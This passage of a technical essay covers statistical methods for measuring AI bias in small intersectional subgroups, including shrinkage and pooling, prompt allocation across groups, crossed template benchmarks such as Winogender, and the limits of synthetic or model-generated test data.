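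The penalty shrinks the interaction term more for smaller subgroups. If the other terms stay fixed and a subgroup's measured result is r points above the additive prediction, its interaction term is r − λσₐ²/2, or zero if that is negative. In the example above, r is 14 points. With λ at 0.25, the estimate for Black women would be 38% with 100 prompts and 32% with 25. With 10 prompts, the interaction term would be zero, and the estimate would equal the additive prediction of 26%.

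Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow here because the penalty biases the estimates by design. Herlihy and colleagues therefore refit the model, penalising only the terms the lasso dropped. They then resample the differences between the measured and fitted results and repeat the procedure to see how much the estimates vary.

They also use a *goodness-of-fit test* to check whether a harm is greater than the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. They fit two models without the penalty, one with terms for race and gender and a larger one that adds terms for their combinations. If the larger model reduces the squared error by more than chance would explain, some combinations depart from the additive prediction.

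### Tests on hospital and speech data

In their main experiment, Herlihy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true result for every subgroup. They then drew evaluation sets of 5,000 and estimated six measures, such as accuracy, for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. Eight of the subgroups had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Of 620 women over 80, only six were Hispanic.

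| Method | What it does | Accuracy of estimates | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | Uses only the subgroup's own data | Much worse, especially for small subgroups | Reliable |
| James–Stein | Pulls every subgroup towards the overall average by the same fraction | Good | No standard method |
| Empirical Bayes | Pulls small subgroups towards the overall average more strongly | Good, marginally the best for large subgroups | No standard method |
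| Structured regression | Uses the penalised sum above | Good, usually the best for small subgroups | Reliable, up to 20% narrower than separate ones |
| Model-based metrics | Models the scores that the AI system gives to patients | Much worse | Too narrow |

The three shrinkage methods performed similarly, so most of the benefit came from shrinking noisy estimates rather than from the choice of method. Structured regression's main advantages are the intervals and tests it provides.

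The goodness-of-fit tests were less informative. Race, age and gender helped explain differences in accuracy even after the regression accounted for clinical features. These attributes didn't help explain the share of returning patients the model missed, but Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and don't claim it shows equal treatment. The researchers present the tests as a check for intersectional harm, but the interactions they add are between demographic attributes and the patient's outcome, not between race and gender.

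In datasets with artificial outcomes, a test for interactions between race and age detected one that lowered the result for white patients aged 40 to 59 by 27 points, but this was a very large effect in a large subgroup. The test also reported a highly significant interaction in a dataset where the true results depended only on the number of diagnoses, so it can produce false positives. These experiments don't show that the test can detect a moderate harm in a small subgroup.

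The speech experiment used 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers, transcribed by five companies' speech-recognition systems. Error rates were generally highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender still mattered, but the interaction was no longer significant. The second analysis is more credible because each speaker contributed about 41 recordings on average, and recordings of the same speaker are not independent.

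*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method, which divides each subgroup's result into a component that everyone shares, one for each attribute and combination of attributes, and one specific to the subgroup. It estimates from the data how much each kind of component varies. The method was more accurate than structured regression and a James–Stein method, both on the diabetes data and on a task where Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes from census records. The gains were again largest for small subgroups. However, the evaluation excluded subgroups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, so these results don't cover the rarest combinations.

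### Bayesian estimates for each subgroup

A simpler approach starts from a prior for each subgroup, as Ferrara and colleagues' Bayesian test does. For yes-or-no results the usual choice is a beta distribution. For three or more possible answers, such as stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown", it is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta to more categories. Both work like adding imaginary prompts to the real ones. For a rate of negative text, with α imaginary negative completions and β others,

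estimate = (negative completions + α) / (prompts + α + β)

With a Dirichlet prior, each possible answer has its own imaginary count.

Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, simulated six subgroups, one of which had only 5% of the people. The rate of favourable outcomes was 5% in that subgroup and 95% in the largest. They estimated the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, whose true value was 2.94. A Bayesian estimate with a beta prior had a lower mean squared error than a bootstrap or the formula above at every dataset size they tried.

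This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian method than it appears, because the methods used different imaginary counts. The Bayesian estimate added a third of a person to each outcome, while the other two added a hundredth. In a dataset of 200, the small subgroup would have about ten people, and there is a 60% chance that none of them would have a favourable outcome. In that case, the formula gives about 6.9 when a hundredth is added, and the Bayesian estimate is about 5.4. But the same formula gives about 3.4 when a third is added, which is the closest of the three to the true value, so the larger imaginary count may explain much of the improvement.

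The prior used by Morina and colleagues also doesn't borrow information, since it pulls every subgroup towards 50% whatever the results for related groups. To borrow information, researchers have to centre the prior on a prediction. In the first example, a prior equivalent to 44 imaginary prompts about Black women, 26% of them negative, gives the same estimate, 31%, as the shrinkage formula.

### Data from outside the benchmark

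Researchers can also use information from other datasets. Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict income and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data from each place, combining information across places typically halved the error compared with estimating each one separately, and it improved the results in all but two. The method needs only averages and counts for each subgroup, so organisations could use it without sharing individual records. For a language model, the extra information could come from the same model's results on another benchmark.

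External data are useful only if they resemble the data of interest. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, studied a model that a US health system used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They had data on 3,649 patients, about 55 of them American Indian or Alaska Native. They added data on 8,449 other patients to help estimate how likely someone with a given medical record was to belong to each group. Their method gives the external data a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much they improve those estimates. The weight was 0.004, so the method made almost no use of the external data.

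The new estimates for Black patients were still considerably more precise than those from an older method, mainly because they used more of the patients in the original data. Including the extra patients requires assuming that group membership does not help predict a patient's untreated risk once the medical record is known. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the 95% interval for the share of high-risk patients the model missed still ran from 0 to 100%.

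### How pooling can hide a harm

Intersectional analysis is meant to find harms that race and gender don't explain separately, but shrinkage pulls each result towards the value predicted from race and gender separately. Suppose that, in the first example, the model's true rate of negative text about Black women is 40%. With 25 prompts, the shrunken estimate would average 31%. Its typical error would be 9.6 points, barely below the 9.8 points for a separate estimate, and would mostly make the model look fairer than it is. Its 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 57% of the time. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards "less disparity".

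Pooling can still make it easier to find the worst-affected subgroup. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated treatment effects in several patient subgroups. Shrinkage identified the subgroup with the worst effect 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% for separate estimates, where noise can easily make another subgroup look worst. But the shrinkage intervals for that subgroup contained its true effect only 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

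*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) found a similar trade-off in simulated school mathematics tests. For ten US states with unusual results, a standard pooled model's 95% intervals for small racial groups contained the true average only 50% of the time. A more flexible model, which estimates separately how much each effect varies between states, achieved 93%, but its estimates were off by an average of 10.7 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 7.5 for the standard model. Pooled estimates can thus be closer to the truth even when their intervals miss it far more often than the stated 5%. An auditor who wants to rule out a serious harm should give more weight to the reliability of the intervals.

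Researchers who use pooling don't have to assume that the effects are additive. They can keep the interaction terms, test whether these improve the fit, and publish each subgroup's raw count beside the pooled estimate. A reader who sees "10 of 25" next to "31%" can tell that pooling lowered the rate by 9 points. This is good practice, and it works when a subgroup has a reasonable amount of data.

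The reply fails for the smallest subgroups, because an interaction can be detected only from their own few prompts. In a comparison of Black and white women and men with n prompts for each subgroup, the interaction is the race gap among women minus the race gap among men. Its standard error is

SE(interaction) = 2√( p(1 − p)/n )

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall race gap, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many prompts as detecting a race gap of the same size. At a 20% rate, a test has 80% power only if the interaction is at least about 48 points with 22 prompts per subgroup, or about 11 points with 400. Keeping the interaction term in the model doesn't help if the penalty then sets it to zero. A raw count of 2 out of 5 also gives very little information about a subgroup's rate.

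### A missed interaction between caste and class

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had 13 open language models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer 82 questions about the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian people, each described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They fitted an additive model and measured how far the average answers for 738 pairs of attributes, such as transgender and queer, departed from its predictions. To see what chance alone would produce, they kept these predictions and randomly reversed the signs of the leftover differences, which cancels any interactions between attributes but preserves their individual effects.

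Rahul and colleagues compared the additive test with a common rule that treats a combination of attributes as intersectional if its result is worse than the result for either attribute alone. Two biases that add up without interacting also satisfy that rule. On artificial data with no interactions, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, even with a significance test, while the additive test flagged 0.09. On the open models' real answers, the additive test flagged 3.0% of pairs, including several combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation.

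They also tried MAIHDA, a hierarchical model from epidemiology that starts with an additive prediction and adds an adjustment for each subgroup, shrunk toward zero. On artificial answers rounded to whole numbers, it raised at least one false flag in 97% of datasets, compared with 20% for the additive test. These rates are weak evidence about MAIHDA's accuracy as an estimator, because rounding creates some real interactions and MAIHDA doesn't correct for testing hundreds of pairs. They do show that a hierarchical model needs a separate correction before auditors use it to search for harms.

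Forty-seven combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 people each, so the main audit didn't test them. Rahul and colleagues then took individual descriptions and changed Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class, or both, leaving everything else the same. In 12 of the 13 open models, the interaction between caste and class was larger than in a reference comparison where they expected almost none. It was about as large as the interaction for queer transgender people, which the main audit had found in every model. They needed the new matched prompts to detect it, because pooling the original answers would probably have kept the estimates for poor Dalits close to the additive prediction.

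These results concern the traits that models attribute to people, and those attributions may or may not lead to harm. About half of the pairs that the main audit flagged did not reappear in a fresh sample, so a single flagged pair is weak evidence.

### Few applications to language-model benchmarks

Most tests of pooling have used medical records, census data or speech. The few applications to language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern groups that aren't demographic. *DEPART* (2026) fits a hierarchical Bayesian model to results in different languages, partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. Rahul and colleagues study demographic subgroups, but they test for interactions rather than producing pooled estimates. None of this work gives pooled estimates for combinations of race, gender and religion on a text benchmark such as BBQ.

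The closest model for such a study is probably Kawano, Li and Parker's *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). They start with an easily obtained prediction for every item, such as an automatic grader's score, and correct its average error using a sample of properly graded items. They then apply the same kind of shrinkage as in the first example. They tested the method on a benchmark with 34 types of task and on user-rated conversations in 63 domains. The pooled estimates were more accurate than separate ones, and their intervals contained the true values about as often as intended.

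Kawano and colleagues also show that more data can't fix a biased sample. When they sampled responses that users had rejected about twice as often as other responses, the estimates stayed biased however many they included, and the intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. Pooling wouldn't correct a biased choice of prompts either. In BBQ, an additive prediction for Black women would mix the effects of race and gender with those of the stereotypes chosen for each group. A crossed design would be a better first test of pooling.

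## How many prompts each group should get

Reweighting and pooling work with the prompts a benchmark already has. Researchers building or expanding a benchmark can instead correct its coverage before they test any model. They first have to decide what to measure, because dividing the prompts to get the most precise average for a population produces a poor estimate for its smallest group.

### Dividing 2,000 prompts

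Suppose researchers can run 2,000 independent prompts about five groups, divided by the US population shares that Zhang and colleagues use: 58.9% White, 19.1% Hispanic, 13.6% Black, 6.3% Asian and 2.1% Other. Suppose also that the model writes negative text for 20% of each group's prompts, so a group with nₖ prompts has a standard error of √(0.16/nₖ). The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

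| Allocation | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Other | Error for Other | Error for population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,178 | 382 | 272 | 126 | 42 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Square-root | 779 | 444 | 375 | 255 | 147 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Half-and-half | 789 | 391 | 336 | 263 | 221 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Three of these rules belong to one family, known as power allocation. With qₖ for a group's population share,

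nₖ = n qₖᵃ / Σⱼ qⱼᵃ

Setting the exponent a to 1 gives proportional allocation, 0 gives equal allocation, and ½ gives the square-root compromise. The half-and-half row is the average of the proportional and equal rows. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, a paper on survey methods, credits this kind of mix to Costa, Satorra and Ventura, whose method lets the surveyor choose any weighting of the two.

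Here, both compromises raise the error of the population average by only about a tenth of a point and cut the error for the smallest group by roughly half or more. The half-and-half mix gives a more precise estimate for the smallest group than the square-root rule does, but its estimates for Hispanic and Black people are each about 0.1 points less precise.

For a fairness benchmark, though, equal allocation is usually the better starting point because its weakness takes far fewer prompts to fix. Researchers would need about 4,100 prompts with equal groups to bring the error of the population average back down to 0.9 points, but about 19,000 with proportional groups to bring the smallest group's error down to 2.0. They can still report a population average from equal groups by weighting the results afterwards.

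Equal allocation makes two comparisons less precise. The standard error of the gap between White and Hispanic people rises from 2.4 points to 2.8, and that of the gap between White and Black people rises from 2.7 to 2.8. But the standard error of the gap between White people and the smallest group falls by much more, from 6.3 to 2.8.

Researchers can also work backwards from the precision they need. *Sample allocation* describes a method that sets a maximum error for each group and for the population, then searches for the smallest total sample that meets every limit. The paper limits relative errors, but the method works equally well with standard errors. If the standard error can be at most 3 points for each group and 1 point for the population average, about 1,755 prompts are enough: 899 for White people, 292 for Hispanic people, 208 for Black people and 178 for each of the other two groups.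 The square-root rule uses 2,000 prompts and still leaves the smallest group's error above the limit.

Detecting a 5-point gap between any two groups with 80% power takes about 1,000 prompts per group, or 5,000 across five groups. With 400 per group, the smallest gap detectable at the same power is about 8 points.

### Allocation by variability

Some groups' scores vary more than others', and it takes more prompts to estimate an average from scores that vary a lot. *Neyman allocation* takes this into account. If Sₖ is the standard deviation of group k's scores, the population average has a variance of

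Σₖ qₖ² Sₖ² / nₖ

One more prompt about group k lowers this by about qₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ². Whenever that saving is larger for one group than for another, moving a prompt between them helps. At the best division the savings are therefore equal, which means that

nₖ = n qₖ Sₖ / Σⱼ qⱼ Sⱼ

For yes-or-no scores, Sₖ is √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), so if every group has a rate of 20%, the rule gives the same numbers as proportional allocation. If the rate is instead 10% for White and Asian people, 20% for Hispanic and Black people and 50% for the smallest group, the smallest group gets 62 prompts, up from 42. That is still far too few, because the rule is designed for the population average, which a group with 2.1% of the population hardly affects.

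To treat the groups as equally important, researchers can drop qₖ from the formula. With the same rates, White and Asian people then get 316 prompts each, Hispanic and Black people get 421 each, and the smallest group gets 526. This is only slightly better than equal allocation. When one group has a 10% rate and another has a 50% rate, the best split of a fixed number of prompts lowers the standard error of the gap by only 3%. Allocating prompts by variability helps more when scores have no fixed range or one group's rate is close to zero.

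Bankier's version of power allocation, a related rule, can have the opposite effect. It replaces the standard deviation with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The rule is designed to give equal relative precision, so it favours groups with low rates. For two groups of equal size with rates of 5% and 40%, Bankier's rule gives the 5% group 3.6 times as many prompts as the other, whereas Neyman's gives the 40% group 2.2 times as many. Bankier's rule is therefore of little use to an auditor looking for groups that attract a lot of hostile text. Both methods are still used in official statistics, and *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) covers them together.

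Prompts can also differ in cost. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, part of an online textbook, looks for the smallest variance from a fixed budget. The solution divides each group's share by the square root of its cost per prompt, so a group whose prompts cost four times as much gets half as many. This is sensible for a business survey but not for a fairness benchmark, because prompts cost most for the groups that researchers know least about, and those groups are usually short of prompts already.

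### Selecting from existing text

When raw text is plentiful, researchers can balance a benchmark by taking a smaller share of the passages about the larger group. Webster, Recasens and colleagues did this for GAP, the pronoun test based on Wikipedia (*Mind the GAP*, 2018). They searched for passages that name two people of the same gender and contain a pronoun that could refer to either. The search returned nine masculine passages for every feminine one. They selected feminine passages at a higher rate until the numbers were equal, and sent 8,604 passages to human raters, with three raters for each passage.

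The researchers lost almost nothing by leaving out most of the masculine passages, because they could never have paid raters to label them all. Balancing the groups also made the comparison between them more precise. If a system answers about 60% of questions correctly, the difference in accuracy between 1,000 masculine and 1,000 feminine passages has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With 2,000 passages in the original nine-to-one ratio, the standard error would be 3.7 points.

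Keeping the balance was harder because in many feminine passages both names belonged to the same person, often a woman with a stage name and a married name. Those passages were useless for the test, and removing them left too many masculine ones, so Webster and colleagues discarded masculine passages that raters had already labelled. After this and other filters, 4,454 passages remained, or 52% of the original selection. Collecting more than the target number for each group helps keep a benchmark balanced, since quality checks may remove more from one group than from another.

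GAP's masculine and feminine examples also differ in content, even though there are equal numbers of each. Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in films and television, so a gender gap in scores on GAP may partly reflect a difference between fictional and real people. They ran four systems on GAP and on OntoNotes, an older collection with about twice as many masculine examples as feminine ones. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when a system misses correct links or makes wrong ones.

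| System | GAP, masculine | GAP, feminine | OntoNotes, masculine | OntoNotes, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (2013) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 53.2 |
| Neural (2015) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Neural (2016) | 68.4 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
| Neural (2017) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

The 2017 system has the smallest gender gap on GAP and by far the largest on OntoNotes. Sampling error may explain some of this, because the 1,095 feminine examples in OntoNotes come from only 104 clusters of linked mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine examples. But the two collections also contain different kinds of text, and balancing the pronouns in one of them can't show which gap better reflects how the system treats women in general.

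### Writing prompts and crossing groups

When existing text runs out, writers have to supply the remaining prompts. Raising the smallest group from 42 prompts to 400 takes 358 new ones, because copies of the existing 42 add no information. Using every template with every group reduces the writing, so five groups of 400 prompts need 400 templates instead of 2,000 separate prompts. It also makes the estimated gap between two groups more precise. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for unrelated prompts.

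Winogender, introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), is a compact example. It covers 60 occupations, with two templates for each. For the paramedic, the pronoun refers to the paramedic in one template and to the passenger in the other. Each template has a version with a specific second person, such as "the passenger", and a version with "someone", and each version is written with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral pronoun. The 120 templates therefore produce 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers checked every sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 718 of them.

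Only the pronoun changes, so different answers for "he" and "she" are direct evidence that gender affected the system. The three systems tested gave different answers for 68%, 28% and 13% of the masculine–feminine pairs. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the test can show gender bias but can't rule it out, because it covers only one kind of bias in one kind of sentence.

A benchmark can be balanced on one feature and skewed on another. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) counted Winogender's templates by the grammatical case of the pronoun. The pronoun was the subject ("he") in 89 templates, a possessive ("his") in 27 and an object ("him") in 4. They wrote enough new templates to have 120 of each, fixed other faults and retested nine systems, whose scores fell by 10 points on average.

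The new balance explains part of that fall. For FLAN-T5-xl, one of the best systems, it accounts for about 4 of the 8 points. The system resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns, 89.3% of possessives and 81.9% of objects on the new dataset. These rates would average 92.8% with Winogender's mix of cases, but they average 88.5% with equal numbers. The old skew didn't favour "he" over "she", because every template took both, but Winogender could reveal very little about object pronouns. This matters because Gautam and colleagues found that a system's bias can differ between "him" and "his".

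Two researchers with linguistic training wrote the templates and described the process as "particularly challenging and time-consuming". Each pair of sentences had to be identical up to the pronoun and then end in two different, unambiguous ways. Every extra pronoun narrowed the choice of wording. For example, 17% of Winogender's templates needed changes to fit singular "they", because "he was" becomes "they were". But once the templates existed, adding the newer pronoun "xe" required no new templates, and the dataset grew to 360 × 4 = 1,440 sentences.

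### Crossing several axes at once

In Anthropic's 2023 discrimination test, Tamkin and colleagues crossed nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races with 70 decision scenarios. Each category therefore has as many prompts as the others on its axis, and every intersection of age, gender and race has the same number.

| Breakdown | Categories | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 3,150 |
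| Race | 5 | 1,890 |
| Age | 9 | 1,050 |
| Race and gender | 15 | 630 |
| All three | 135 | 70 |

Tamkin and colleagues' benchmark has 630 prompts for Native American women, and few other benchmarks have that many. But they estimated only the separate effects of age, race and gender, and left intersections to future work. They could use the same data to study intersections by adding interaction terms to their model. The precision of those estimates would still depend on the 70 scenarios, since all 630 prompts for a subgroup are variations on them.

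Crossing every demographic attribute requires many model runs. A sixth race would add 1,890 prompts, and a fourth axis with six religions would raise the total to 56,700. Researchers who need only the separate effects can run a random fraction of the combinations for each scenario, which keeps the groups roughly balanced but leaves fewer prompts for each intersection. Some scenarios also don't suit every combination. Tamkin and colleagues removed templates about children and students to avoid phrases such as "a 90-year-old child".

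Among more recent benchmarks, *Silenced Biases* (2025) balances groups, with ten on each of its sixteen axes, while *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) balances categories, drawing about 180 questions from each of BBQ's 11. The total of roughly 2,000 questions is a thirtieth of the full benchmark, so it takes much less computation to run. But even the smallest category, sexual orientation, shrank from 864 questions to 180, which more than doubles its standard error if the questions are independent. Drawing 864 from every category would have kept all the sexual orientation questions and needed about 9,500 in total. Drawing equally from each category also leaves the groups within it as uneven as they were in BBQ.

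### Testing uncertain groups further

In *adaptive sampling*, researchers first test a small batch of prompts for every group, then use the remaining prompts on the groups whose results are least certain. Survey researchers do something similar when they use a small preliminary sample to estimate the variability that Neyman's formula requires, as *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* suggests.

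The gain is modest when there are only a few groups. With 400 prompts each, the five groups with rates of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% have standard errors of 1.5 to 2.5 points. If researchers first estimate the rates from a small batch, they can give about 670 prompts to the group at 50% and 240 to each group at 10%, which brings every group's standard error to about 1.9 points.

Adaptive sampling is more useful for searching through many subgroups. An even split of 2,000 prompts over 90 subgroups gives each about 22 and a standard error of 8.5 points. A researcher could instead test 10 prompts per subgroup, pick the five with the highest rates and use the remaining 1,100 prompts on those. Each would get 220 new prompts and a standard error of 2.7 points. But the first round may miss the worst-treated subgroup. If that subgroup has a true rate of 40% and the other 89 have 20%, it reaches the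 top five only a little over 40% of the time. A larger first round would find it more often but leave fewer prompts for the second.

Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test for significance after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as they find a gap, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the stages in advance and testing the final claim only on prompts from the last stage.

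Rahul and colleagues' follow-up on caste and class is an example of a useful second stage because it tested combinations that were too rare in their main audit.

Adaptive sampling requires a supply of fresh prompts for whichever group turns out to need them. It also makes models harder to compare, because two models may end up with different prompts. It suits an audit of one model better than a public leaderboard.

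### Synthetic test data

Where real examples are scarce, researchers can have a computer generate them. The most direct test of this idea comes from van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. They worked with records of people, such as census entries and hospital files, and with models that predict an outcome from them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator, a program that learns to produce realistic records, on the real test set.
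2. Generate records for each subgroup until it has as many as the largest subgroup.
3. Measure the prediction model's accuracy on the generated records.

The estimates were checked against accuracy on a much larger set of held-back real records, which was treated as the true value. For the census data, the test set had about 2,100 people and the held-back set about 19,600. On intersections of two attributes, the synthetic estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points, while estimates from the real test set alone were off by 20.3.

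The method can help with a small subgroup because the generator learns patterns from everyone's data, such as how education relates to income, and applies them to the subgroup. It adds no new information about the subgroup, and like other forms of pooling, it can hide whatever is unusual about that group.

The reported errors are also hard to interpret. Van Breugel and colleagues left out intersections with fewer than 100 people so that the estimates they compared would be reliable. The average error of 11.9 points therefore doesn't apply to the smallest subgroups, which need help most. With at least 100 people, an accuracy estimate has a standard error of at most 5 points, so chance alone should produce an average error of about 4 points in the real test set, but the reported error is 20. Something other than small samples must account for most of the difference, and the paper doesn't explain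 what.

Results for single racial groups in the census data are mixed. For two groups that each made up about 1% of the records, the synthetic estimates were off by about 1 point. Ordinary estimates from the roughly 20 real people in each group would usually be much worse. But for a group with 9% of the records, the synthetic estimate was off by 17.6 points, while an ordinary estimate from the roughly 190 real people in that group would have had a standard error below 4 points. Across the five groups, one alternative generator had errors of 16 to 27 points, and another had errors of 24 to 38 points.

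The researchers measured this kind of uncertainty by training several generators and comparing their results. The resulting intervals were 10 to 20 points wide for subgroups with fewer than 10 real members, and the researchers advise collecting more real data for these subgroups. Training took between 1.5 and 38 minutes per dataset, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

### Generated prompts

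Synthetic records include generated outcomes, which may be wrong. Language-model benchmarks avoid this problem because the model under test gives a real response to each generated prompt. However, the prompts may still not be a fair sample of what people would write about the group.

Prompts written by a language model may contain the model's stereotypes. If the model writes about crime more often for one group than for another, the prompts will create a false gap between the groups, just as uneven subject matter does in human-written text.

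Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to write the test may bias the range of situations it covers. They reviewed all 96 generated templates and, to be cautious, rejected 26. This review did not cover the completed prompts, in which Christian and Mazor later found unintended differences in wording. Zhang and colleagues add that generated text may lack the richness and unpredictability of ordinary writing. If the prompts are near-copies of one another, they also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct prompts would.

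Researchers can calculate how much bias is tolerable for a small group. Suppose they add 358 generated prompts to the 42 real ones from the start of this section. The standard error falls from 6.2 points to 2.0, but any difference between the model's rates on generated and real prompts now shifts the group's average. The total error falls only if the two rates are within about 6.5 points of each other. Researchers can't confirm this with only 42 real prompts, because the estimated difference between the rates also has a standard error of 6.5 points.

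Researchers can partly address this problem by also generating prompts about a large group and comparing them with the many real prompts about that group. This would show whether the generated prompts are generally too mild or too harsh, but it could miss a stereotype that appears only in prompts about the small group. It is safer to have the language model write scenarios that mention no group, then use ordinary software to insert the group terms. If the language model has to write about each group separately, researchers can remove the group terms afterwards and ask people to guess which group each prompt was about. If people guess correctly more often than they would by chance, the prompts differ in more than the group they name.
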